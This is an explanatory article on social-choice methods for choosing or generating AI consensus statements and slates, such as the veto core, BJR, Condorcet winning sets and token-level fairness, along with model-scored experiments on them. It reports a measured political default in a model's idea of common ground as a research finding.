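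*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the standard definition of independence of clones, which goes back to the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Statements are clones if no voter ranks any other statement between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner is one of the clones, and never changes any other statement's chance of winning. The Schulze method has this property.

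Chooi and colleagues, who include all three of those authors, nevertheless object to using it to find common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable, a clone-proof rule treats them as a single candidate. A slight majority that prefers the insult can then make the insult win. In the veto core, the 99 neutral statements make up 99% of the statements, so any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult.

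They also call the property brittle, because statements are clones only if *every* voter ranks them together. One voter who ranks the insult between two neutral drafts breaks the condition. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that Schulze fails a stricter test, which requires that people with limited reasoning ability could see for themselves that clones make no difference. Two other clone-proof rules pass it.

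Merging duplicate drafts before applying the veto core would not settle the dispute. With one neutral statement and one insult, each would count for half, so only a majority could block the insult. But counting every duplicate can also do harm, as in the last row of the table above, where the many bland drafts let bloc C block *m*. Repetition may be evidence that a position is mainstream, or it may only show that the model tends to produce it. Which is true probably differs from model to model, so neither side's rule is safe without some check on the drafts. The original Habermas Machine had little such protection. Tessler and colleagues report that it took no special steps to make its candidates diverse and only avoided proposing exactly the same one twice.

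Its designers can reply that minority opinions influenced the winning statements in their experiments. Chooi and colleagues accept this but point out that the finding is an average, so it does not guarantee minority influence in every group.

### Writing a fair statement token by token

The Schulze method and the veto core both choose among finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this gives the language model too much control over what people can choose, so they build fairness into the writing process. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their method prompts a model separately with each participant's opinion and records the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A participant's score for a text is the product of these probabilities over its tokens.

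In a toy example in the 2026 conference version, one person favours solar power and another favours nuclear power. After the opening words "We should", the continuation "invest in clean energy" has a probability of 0.7 for both people. Adding "with a diverse portfolio" has a probability of 0.8 for the solar supporter and 0.9 for the nuclear supporter, so the full statement scores 0.56 and 0.63 when the probabilities are multiplied. Ending with "prioritizing solar" instead gives scores of 0.49 and 0.14, and "We should go nuclear" scores 0.2 and 0.6. Max-min picks the diverse portfolio statement because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the lower score of either alternative.

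The method's fairness guarantee applies to a lottery, in which each possible statement has some probability of being published. A lottery is in the *ex-ante core* ("ex ante" means before the draw) if no coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements as it liked. With the town's ratings as the scores, publishing *m* for certain is in the core. Publishing *v* for certain is not, because bloc A could put its 60% on *a* and expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 instead of 3. Publishing *a* for certain is not either, because B could use its 25% to expect 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 instead of 0.

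To find such a lottery, the method maximises the product of everyone's expected scores, called Nash welfare. In the town, this also gives *m* for certain. If there were no compromise statement, and each bloc rated its own statement 6 and the others 0, the lottery would publish *a* with a probability of 60%, *b* with 25% and *c* with 15%. This is fair in advance, but the council still ends up with one text, most likely *a*. It would be odd to call that a consensus just because the other blocs' statements had a chance of being chosen.

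The number of possible texts is also a problem, since even two options for each token give about 10<sup>15</sup> texts of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing several tokens at once. The guarantee then covers only the texts that remain, and they prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the texts removed may be exactly the ones that everyone values.

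They also search directly for the text with the best max-min score, since many uses require a single statement. Picking the best token at each step tends to produce uninformative words whenever any commitment would displease someone. Looking several tokens ahead helps, because a controversial opening may lead to a qualification that makes the whole sentence acceptable. Another version, beam search, keeps several promising partial texts at each step and drops the rest.

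Blair and Larson acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for the single statement. Even the lottery is fair only with respect to the model's probabilities, and Blair and Larson describe the correlation between these probabilities and people's ratings, in data from 42 people, as "somewhat low". Following Revel and Pénigaud, they advise against treating the output as binding.

### Approving a text clause by clause

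Many groups vote on one clause at a time instead of choosing between complete texts. Citizens' assemblies often vote on recommendations this way, and an organisation could build an *AI constitution*, a written set of principles used to train or steer an AI model, from principles that each won a majority. But a majority may not support the whole text even if each part wins a majority. Suppose five residents vote on the three parts of *m*.

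| Resident | Close the street from midday | Build a car park | Run a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 | yes, 3–2 |

In this example of Anscombe's paradox, every clause passes, but residents 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three clauses. If people vote for a document only when they agree with most of it, the full plan loses 3–2, and a plan to do none of these things would beat it.

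*The Price of Majority Support* (2022) cites a "rule of three-fourths", under which the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least 75% across the clauses. In the table they average 60%. A consultation is therefore fairly safe from the paradox if it keeps only clauses with very broad support, but not if it accepts bare majorities. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a second condition that rules out the paradox, which is that every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the clauses.

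*The Price of Majority Support* also suggests choosing, from the packages with majority support, the one closest to the clause-by-clause result. Here the council could drop the bus. Residents 1, 2, 4 and 5 would then each agree with two of the three decisions, so the plan would pass 4–1 even though a majority wanted the bus. This method treats all clauses as equally important, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) considers unrealistic. If resident 3 cares only about the bus, dropping it does more harm than a count of clauses shows.

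Clause-by-clause voting can also produce a document that contradicts itself. Suppose the town has three equally large groups. The first wants to close the street, believes that closing it requires a car park, and therefore wants to build one. The second wants to close the street but thinks no car park is needed. The third agrees that closure would require a car park but wants neither the closure nor the car park. Each group's views are consistent, but two-thirds vote to close the street, two-thirds agree that closure requires a car park, and two-thirds vote against building one.

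Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid the dilemma if it must decide every question, treat all people alike and apply the same rule to every clause. A language model editing the document could easily remove the contradiction, but it would have to overrule a majority on at least one clause. The organisers should therefore show residents which clauses the model changed and let them vote on the complete text.

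## What theorems guarantee when there is a slate

Unlike the veto core, a guarantee for slates can give a group its own statement if the group is large enough and its members agree.

### Justified representation and balance

Haris Aziz and several co-authors defined *justified representation* (JR) in 2017 for committee elections in which voters approve or reject each candidate. With n voters and k seats, JR requires that in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same candidate, at least one voter approves of someone elected. If 100 residents are choosing a slate of five statements and 20 of them approve of the same statement, at least one of those 20 must approve of a statement on the slate.

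A badly skewed slate can satisfy JR. Suppose the town publishes *a*, *b* and three versions of *c*. Every resident can find their favourite, so the slate satisfies JR, yet three of the five places go to statements for the 15 people in bloc C. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives a starker example, where nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each opinion, satisfy JR but suggest an even split.

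Fish and colleagues solve this problem by limiting how many people one statement can represent. Their axiom, *balanced justified representation* (BJR), requires a way of matching every participant to one statement on the slate so that each statement gets an equal share of the participants, n/k rounded up or down. Write ω(i) for the statement matched to participant i, and u<sub>i</sub>(α) for that person's rating of a statement α. The matching fails if there is a coalition S, a statement α and a rating θ for which all of the following hold:

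- |S| ≥ n/k, so the coalition is at least as large as the quota.
- u<sub>i</sub>(α) ≥ θ for every i in S, so all its members rate α at θ or higher.
- u<sub>i</sub>(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S, so all of them rate their own matched statement below θ.

A slate satisfies BJR if at least one balanced matching passes this test. The statement α can be any text someone could write, not only one from a list of drafts.

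The slate with three versions of *c* fails because only 20 members of bloc A can be matched to *a*. The other 40 get statements they rate 0 or 1, although they all rate *a* at 6. The slate must therefore include *a* three times, which BJR allows.

The common threshold θ makes BJR weaker than it might be. Suppose a new statement would raise one person's rating from 1 to 2 and another's from 4 to 5. Both would gain, but this doesn't violate BJR because no single θ is above both old ratings and no higher than both new ones. A stricter axiom would be violated whenever the whole coalition prefers a new statement, but Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy it.

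### Building the slate one quota at a time

Fish and colleagues use a greedy process, meaning one that makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it. With 100 residents and five statements, it works as follows:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and match it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
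3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with everyone else.

| Round | People remaining | Statement added | Matched to | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 60, B 25, C 15 | *a* | 20 from A | 6 |
| 2 | A 40, B 25, C 15 | *a* | 20 from A | 6 |
| 3 | A 20, B 25, C 15 | *a* | 20 from A | 6 |
| 4 | B 25, C 15 | *b* | 20 from B | 6 |
| 5 | B 5, C 15 | *v* | 5 from B, 15 from C | 3 |

Statements *a* and *b* tie in the first three rounds, but the order in which the process picks them does not affect the final slate. In the last round only 20 people remain, so the 20th-highest rating is also the lowest. The five people left over from B rate *c* at 1, and the members of C rate *m* at 2, so the vague statement *v* wins with a lowest rating of 3.

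The three copies of *a* show A's weight, since A has 60% of the residents and fills 60% of the slate. A council could also show this by printing *a* once with the number 60 beside it. Bloc C is five people short of a quota, so it has to share *v* with the remainder of B. In practice, a model would probably write three different statements for A, which could reveal differences within the bloc, but the axiom doesn't require this. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that neither JR nor BJR accounts for diversity and proposes a version that does.

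The process always satisfies BJR, and the proof is short. Suppose a coalition had a valid complaint, with all its members rating α at θ or higher. Consider the round in which the process first sets aside one of its members. The whole coalition was present until then, so α was available with at least a quota of ratings at θ or higher. The process must therefore have picked a statement that did at least as well, and everyone matched to it rates it at θ or higher. This includes the coalition member set aside in that round, so the coalition has no valid complaint.

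The first step is the hard part in practice, because it requires writing the best possible statement for a group that nobody has yet identified. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but struggled to work out which people belonged together. They therefore used software to cluster people with similar opinions, had the model write a statement for each cluster, and chose among the statements using predicted ratings.

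### What BJR leaves open

BJR protects a bloc only from being wholly ignored, and only if the bloc reaches the quota. With five places, the slate *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *b* also satisfies BJR. The members of C rate everything on it at 0 or 1, but there are only 15 of them, fewer than the quota.

The slate *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *c* also satisfies the axiom, and it gives C its own statement. Five members of B then have to be matched to *c*, which they rate 1, but five people are too few to violate the axiom. The residents' mean rating of their matched statements is 5.75 on this slate, against 5.4 on the one from the greedy process. The greedy process misses this slate because it selects statements by the lowest rating within each group of 20. An older method, the Greedy Monroe Rule, uses the group's total rating instead and would have chosen *c* in the last round. Since the axiom allows both slates,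 whether C's position appears depends on the process used.

Even a bloc above the quota can get less than its share if its members' tastes differ a little. In an example from Fish and colleagues, three of six participants approve the same two statements, and the slate has four places, so the three deserve two of them by size. Yet a slate can satisfy BJR with only one statement for them, approved by only two of the three, because the third person alone is less than the quota of 1.5. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which concerns slates of AI responses, uses a guarantee that this slate would violate. If a group is large enough for two places and all its members rate some omitted response at t or higher, the slate must contain at least two responses that somebody in the group rates that highly, though it could be the same person for both.

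With k = 1, BJR excludes almost nothing. The quota is then the whole town, so a complaint is valid only if all 100 residents rate the chosen statement below θ and all of them rate some other statement at θ or higher. Statements *a*, *b* and *c* pass because each has some residents who rate it 6. Statement *m* passes because A rates it 5 and no statement gets 5 from everyone. Statement *v* passes because no other statement gets more than 2 from everyone. BJR would accept *a* as the town's consensus statement even though 40 people rate it 0, whereas the proportional veto core contains only *m*. BJR would reject a text that nobody rates above 2, but a council could rule that out without a theorem.

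At k = 1, the greedy process becomes the max-min rule and returns *v*. An organiser cannot assume that a method's good guarantee for slates will also hold when the method is used to choose a single statement.

A slate also contains no ranking of its statements and no decision between them. With three places, the slate *a*, *b*, *c* satisfies BJR, and no quota of residents can demand *m*, because nobody prefers *m* to their own bloc's statement. The axiom only tests whether a slate has failed any group, so a slate can satisfy it while leaving out a proposal that many people could accept.

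### Why each statement covers a whole viewpoint

Some older axioms let people add up what they get from every member of a committee. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) and *full justified representation* (FJR) work this way, and both also rule out skewed slates. But they can favour vague texts. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and two places:

| | Specific statement 1 | Specific statement 2 | Vague statement 1 | Vague statement 2 |
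|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two specific statements give each person a total of 3, and the two vague ones give each person 4. The specific pair therefore fails EJR and FJR, although it is the only slate that satisfies BJR. The same thing happens in the town, where the slate *a*, *b*, *c* gives every resident a total of 7 points but three sentences like *v* would give everyone 9. The council would then learn only that people want a pleasant centre.

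Adding up the ratings makes little sense for whole viewpoints, because three texts that capture a view "well" do not add up to one that captures it "exceptionally". Counting only each person's favourite would avoid the vague slates but bring back JR's problem with skewed slates, so Fish and colleagues require a balanced matching.

Addition is more reasonable for a list of separate projects, because a resident who gets both a bus stop and a bench is better off than one who gets only the bench. Theorists have recently proved a much stronger guarantee for this case. A list of k projects is in the *core* if no coalition can use its proportional share of the places to pick projects that every member prefers. If 100 residents share a list of four projects, 50 of them would have a valid complaint if they could name two projects such that each of the 50 approved more of those two than of the four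 on the list.

In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved that such a list always exists, settling a central open question (*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*). They also gave an efficient algorithm for finding one, and the computer proof checker Lean has verified the existence theorem.

Their proof gives each voter one unit of imaginary money. Voters spend part of it on chosen projects they approve and keep the rest in reserve, and the reserve must be at least as large as any single payment. No chosen project may collect more than a quota, and the supporters of any rejected project must hold less than a quota in reserve. If a coalition prefers a different list, the proof charges its members the old price for each project that stays and their full reserve for each new one they approve. Every member gets at least one more project than before, so every member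 pays at least one unit. But each new project collects less than a quota and each old one at most a quota, so the coalition has too few members to claim that many places. The difficult part is showing that some list always allows payments that meet the original conditions.

Fish and colleagues prove that a slate can satisfy either the core or BJR while failing the other, even with simple approvals. An organiser has to decide whether the output is a set of viewpoints or a list of things to do before choosing a guarantee, since one designed for the first kind of output can be unsuitable for the second, and vice versa.

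### How many statements to publish

The number k determines which blocs are large enough to count. Bloc C has 15 people, so it first reaches the quota at k = 7. The greedy process gives these slates in the town:

| k | Quota | Slate | Mean rating of matched statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | *v* | 3.00 |
| 2 | 50 | *a*, *v* | 4.50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | *a*, *m*, *v* | 4.61 |
| 4 | 25 | *a*, *a*, *b*, *v* | 5.25 |
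| 5 | 20 | *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *v* | 5.40 |
| 6 | 16.7 | *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *m*, *v* | 5.29 |
| 7 | 14.3 | *a* four times, *b*, *c*, and *m* or *v* | 5.58 to 5.76 |

At k = 7, BJR requires *c*, because all 15 members of C rate it 6 and no other statement satisfies them as much. Two of the seven statements go to 15 people each, and the other five go to 14 each. If *c* goes to 15 people, it covers all of C, and the last 14 people come from A and B and get *m*. If *c* goes to 14 people, one member of C remains and the last group gets *v*.

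Enlarging the slate can remove a statement as well as add one. The compromise *m* is on the slate of three, drops out at four and five, and returns at six. It is included when the people left over from A and B together make up a quota, not because 85 residents like it. Three blocs and three places also do not produce one statement for each bloc, since the slate *a*, *m*, *v* leaves out both *b* and *c*.

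Fish and colleagues suggest generating slates of every acceptable size and keeping the one that fits the participants best. A town willing to print up to six statements should print five if it measures fit by mean rating, but another measure could favor a different size. Larger slates usually fit better, so the upper limit still depends on how much the council will read. That limit determines whether a bloc of 15 is guaranteed a place, so it would be sensible to set it before anyone has seen the blocs.

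Boehmer and colleagues replace k with a total word budget. A coalition can claim a statement if the coalition's share of the participants is at least the statement's share of the budget. With 100 residents and a budget of 100 words, C's 15 members could claim up to 15 words, and *c* is only ten words long. A small bloc can therefore get its own position on the slate if the statement is short enough.

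### When the model cannot read every answer

The greedy process assumes that the model can consider all the remaining participants at once. A national consultation may produce more text than a model can take in, or at least use reliably. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 participants and a slate of five statements, no process can guarantee even plain JR if the model writes each statement from the answers of at most 16 people, no matter how many candidate statements it writes.

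In the proof's example population, any small group has a statement that suits its members perfectly and nobody else. The model keeps returning these narrow statements and never finds the popular ones. Giving it somewhat larger groups does not help much. With 10,000 participants, ten statements and a model that can read 1,250 people's answers at a time, a guarantee would take more than 10<sup>35</sup> requests.

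Real opinions are unlikely to be so irregular. If a statement appeals to people at both ends of a debate, it usually has some appeal in the middle too. Fish and colleagues measure this regularity with the *VC dimension*, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which every subset has a statement that all its members, and no one else in the group, rate above some threshold. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements closer to their own position, the VC dimension is only 4.

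When this number is finite, a modified process that shows the model a random sample in each round satisfies BJR with high probability. As with the veto core, the necessary sample size does not depend on the population size. It grows roughly with the fourth power of k, so doubling the length of the slate multiplies the sample by about 16. This all assumes that the model writes the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. Boehmer and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors in both tasks and declines gradually as the errors grow.

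### How few options a majority needs

BJR is based on quotas of people, but researchers have also studied how many options a slate needs so that no majority would rather have something else. A *Condorcet winning set* is a set of options for which no majority of voters prefers the same outside option to every option in the set. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a single option may not be enough, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

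*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six voters and options numbered 1 to 6. The first voter ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on, with each voter moving the previous voter's first choice to last. Whichever option wins, five of the six voters prefer the one numbered just before it (or 6, if 1 wins). Choosing both 3 and 6 avoids this, since for each other option, at most two voters prefer it to both.

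Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced these sets in 2011. They found elections in which two options are not enough, and proved that the number needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates, so ten are enough for 1,000 candidates. Work published in 2020 implied a limit of 32 for any number of candidates. Charikar and colleagues reduced the limit to six, and *A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five.

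*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. It uses a lottery over the candidates and a cut-off t between 0 and 1. A voter ranks a candidate "high" if they prefer that candidate to a random draw from the lottery with probability greater than t. The lottery can be designed so that no candidate is ranked high by more than a share 1 − t of the voters. If k candidates are drawn from this lottery, then for some draw, at most a share t<sup>k</sup> of the voters prefer a candidate they do not rank high to the whole set. Anyone who prefers a given outsider to the set either belongs to that share or ranks the outsider high, so the outsider's support is at most 1 − t + t<sup>k</sup>. For five candidates the best cut-off is about 0.67, which gives 33.1% + 13.4% = 46.5%, less than a majority.

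The same formula gives a limit for smaller sets. The last column comes from known elections in which, for every set of that size, some candidate outside it has almost that much support.

| Options in the set | An outsider's support need never exceed | Worst known elections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% |

Nobody knows whether three or four options would always be enough. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding an election that needs four as an unsolved problem. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) shows by computer that three suffice whenever there are at most eight alternatives, regardless of the number of voters. A language model can write far more than eight drafts, so this result helps only after someone has cut the list to eight or fewer.

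The problem is also easier when opinions can be represented as points on a plane. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that four options suffice for a Condorcet-winning set if voters prefer options closer to them in straight-line distance. Three suffice if the options are the voters' own positions and distance is either the sum of the differences along the two dimensions or the larger of those differences.

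A council could use these results to draw up a short ballot for a final vote, because no majority would then prefer an option left off the ballot to everything on it. The results do little for minorities. In the town, *a* is a Condorcet winning set by itself, since at most 40 residents prefer anything else. Song and colleagues also object that each voter compares the outsider only with their favourite in the set. They consider this hard to justify for a committee of 20, where people care about more than one member. This matters less for a slate on which each person needs only one statement that expresses their view.

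The worst known elections also show why BJR needs its common threshold. The quota for a slate of five is 20% of voters, but in some elections, whichever five statements are chosen, almost a third of voters prefer the same unchosen statement to all five. If every quota-sized group had a valid complaint whenever all its members preferred the same other statement, no slate would be acceptable in such an election.

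## Tests scored by models

The guarantees in these theorems depend on ratings that, in practice, a language model would mostly have to predict. Researchers have therefore run tests in which a model writes the statements, simulates the participants or scores the result, and sometimes does all three.

These tests are good for comparing methods under equal conditions. An experimenter can give the same voters and statements to five voting rules, repeat this dozens of times and attribute the differences to the rules. No group of volunteers would rank 100 statements that often. But a high score from a model does not mean that real people would endorse the text, and a method can score well only because it suits the model that scores it.

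### Voting rules with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested how close common voting rules come to the proportional veto core. They used 815 profiles of invented American adults from an existing collection and drew 100 of them for each simulated population. One profile describes a 72-year-old Catholic nurse, born in Missouri, who votes Republican and collects vintage medical equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each person's perspective, then ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf.

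Simulated voters' rankings can depend heavily on how the model is asked for them. In one trial the model scored all 100 statements at once, and the resulting rankings almost exactly reversed the order of the statements in the prompt. The researchers got more sensible rankings by having the model pick ten favourite and ten least favourite statements, set those aside and repeat with the rest.

The researchers applied the voting rules to only a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then used all 100 voters and statements to calculate the winner's critical epsilon, the slack needed to stop any coalition from blocking it. They did this for six topics, with 40 elections on abortion, one of the most divisive.

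| Rule | Mean, abortion | 99th percentile, abortion | Means on the other five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0161 | 0.0000 to 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.1432 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.1432 | 0.0030 to 0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.2327 | 0.0050 to 0.0233 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.3101 | 0.0072 to 0.0108 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.3344 | 0.0128 to 0.0460 |

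The veto-based rule had a built-in advantage because it is designed to find a statement in the veto core of the sample, and the test measures distance from the veto core of the whole population. The more useful finding is that 20 drafts, far fewer than the worst-case formula requires, brought the average distance below 0.002.

Schulze did worse, though usually not by much. With 100 voters and 100 statements, a critical epsilon of 0.01 corresponds to one voter or one statement. On abortion, the strongest coalition therefore exceeded the blocking threshold by about one voter on average, and by about 14 in the worst elections. Schulze can override a minority, but it did so only occasionally in these simulations. The Borda count had an equally bad worst case and a slightly better average. Chooi and colleagues suggest it as a practical compromise because it is easy to calculate and explain.

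Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win with only a few first-choice votes, and plurality doesn't account for how much the other voters dislike it.

The gaps between the rules might be wider with ordinary opinions. Every simulated participant was prompted to write a "bridging statement" aimed at finding common ground, so the ballots probably contained few one-sided texts like *a* in the town example. On five of the six topics, even a random statement had an average critical epsilon of about 0.01.

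The researchers also applied the rules to real rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. The rules came out in the same order as in the simulation, so the order does not seem to be an artefact of it. But the measure was still critical epsilon, which does not show whether the voters would have accepted the winner as their common position.

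### A model's own idea of common ground

Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write a new consensus statement instead of choosing an existing one. In one version the model knew only the topic. In others it also received the 20 sampled statements, those statements with the voters' rankings, or descriptions of the 20 voters. The researchers ran the test with the mixed population and then with electorates made up entirely of progressives or entirely of conservatives. These are the mean critical epsilons for abortion:

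| Source of the statement | Mixed | All progressive | All conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement from outside the electorate's own 100 | 0.0700 | 0.2205 | 0.1360 |
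| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |

A critical epsilon of 0.2775 is very high. It could mean, for example, that 80% of the voters preferred the same 48% of the statements to the model's text. With conservative voters, the model that knew only the topic did about twice as badly as a statement picked at random from those written for other profiles. With progressive voters, it did far better than a random statement.

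So the model has a default version of common ground on abortion, which is much closer to what the simulated progressives would accept. Its output stayed close to that default even when it was given 20 statements written for conservative voters. The default looked fair with the mixed population partly because that population also leaned progressive. A keyword search classed 431 of the 815 profiles as progressive and 255 as conservative.

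Part of the problem may be the prompt, which asked for "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives". If everyone in the group is conservative, a text that makes concessions to absent progressives follows this instruction but represents the group badly. A model also simulated the conservative voters, so if it exaggerates conservatives' views, it will also exaggerate the gap. Abortion was the extreme case. On healthcare, the model that was given only the topic did slightly better with conservatives (0.0050) than with the mixed population (0.0080).

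Still, organisers should not assume that a model asked for "the consensus" will reflect their participants' views. The risk is greatest when participants differ from the general public, as members of a church or union often do. It could also affect slates, because a bloc is like-minded by definition and a model writing its statement could drift towards the same default. Asking the model for the bloc's own position rather than middle ground should reduce this risk.

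Giving the model more information did not always help. When it chose among the 100 existing statements on abortion, its choices had a mean critical epsilon of 0.0013. When it also received 20 voters' rankings of those statements, the mean rose to 0.0593, about as bad as a random choice. A voting rule can use the same rankings with simple arithmetic, so it seems better to have the model draft the statements and ordinary software tally the rankings.

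### The least satisfied participant

Blair and Larson compared their token-by-token method with the Habermas Machine on a different measure: how well the text fits the participant it suits least. They took three questions, including whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, and the participants' written opinions from the Habermas Machine's data.

The researchers used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to stand in for the participants. They prompted it with each person's opinion and calculated the *perplexity* of the consensus statement, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as it would be with three equally likely options. Each statement's score was its highest perplexity for any participant, so lower is better.

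Beam search, one version of the paper's method, averaged 2.87. A Habermas Machine recreated with the same small model averaged 9.67, and the original machine's statements averaged 15.69.

This lead may be smaller than it looks, because Llama wrote the texts, simulated the participants and scored the results, and beam search had been minimising the quantity that the test measured. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the original statements may have scored badly because a different model wrote them. In a further experiment with five questions, another small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the texts and three different models judged them. GPT-4.1 ranked the six outputs on behalf of each participant, and the last column gives the average of the worst rank that each method received from any participant.

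| Method | Perplexity, Gemma as judge | Perplexity, Llama as judge | Worst rank out of 6, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 complete drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking several tokens ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine, recreated | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

With GPT-4.1 as judge, beam search scored barely higher than the Habermas Machine, and looking several tokens ahead scored lower. The best method on all three measures was to write 50 complete drafts and keep the one with the lowest perplexity for the least satisfied participant. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from searching for a statement that suits that participant, which does not require considering fairness in the choice of each token.

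Scoring texts by low perplexity can also favor predictable writing. Blair and Larson ran three of the methods on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area. Beam search produced a text about affordable housing, public transport, better roads and being "inclusive and welcoming", which scored 3.29. The recreated Habermas Machine produced a text that mentioned traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees, which scored 14.08. The second text would probably be more useful to a council, but each specific item makes it harder to predict.

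There is some evidence that a prompted model can stand in for a person. When the prompt included the fact that it was morning for the user, probability changed most where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti" in a sentence about what the user was going to eat. On abortion, probabilities also tracked people's real ratings better when the prompt included more of what each person had written. But the correlation was fairly low even with the full text, so a small lead in perplexity is weak evidence of what the people themselves would prefer.

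### Slates of drug reviews and residents' comments

Boehmer and colleagues built PROSE, a system that produces slates within a word budget, using GPT-4o to write statements and predict ratings. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, and on comments from 41 people in the Bowling Green consultation, which had used Polis. The budget was 160 words for each set of reviews and 164 for Bowling Green, so each reviewer was entitled to two words and each resident to four.

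The tests compared PROSE with four simpler methods. One gave GPT-4o only the topic and asked it to guess the range of opinion. Another also gave it everyone's comments. A third grouped similar comments with standard software and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. The last was a version of PROSE that returned five statements of any length.

The judge was GPT-4o again, with a more elaborate prompt. It rated from 1 to 6 how well each person's matched statement captured their view. A 3 means the statement covers most of the person's view with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 means it covers about two-thirds with few contradictions. The last column shows how many of 100 sampled alternative statements gave some group a valid complaint against the slate under BJR, which protects large enough groups from being ignored.

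| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green | Valid complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 | 5 to 19% |
| PROSE, five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 | 20 to 34% |
| Grouping, then writing | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 17 to 37% |
| GPT-4o with all comments | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 13 to 65% |
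| GPT-4o with the topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 | 19 to 68% |

PROSE had the highest mean on all four datasets and the fewest valid complaints. The comparison favoured the two simplest methods in one respect, because the researchers used the judge's ratings to match people to those methods' slates. However, the alternative statements used to check for complaints all came from drafts that PROSE had generated but not selected, so the check may have missed complaints that a different writer's statements would have revealed.

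The weight-loss result is a reason to be cautious about such scores. The slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15, higher than the one it wrote after reading all 80, and the difference between its score and PROSE's was not quite statistically significant. A slate can evidently score fairly well without any input from the people it is meant to represent, at least when their opinions are easy to guess.

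Boehmer and colleagues could not ask the reviewers, whose texts came from a public dataset, but they checked the judge against real votes from Bowling Green. They used 51 people who had voted both for and against at least five comments by others. For 84% of them, the judge gave higher average scores to the comments they had supported than to those they had opposed. Guessing would give about 50%. This check does not show that the judge can reliably measure differences of less than one point, and most of the differences in the table are that small.

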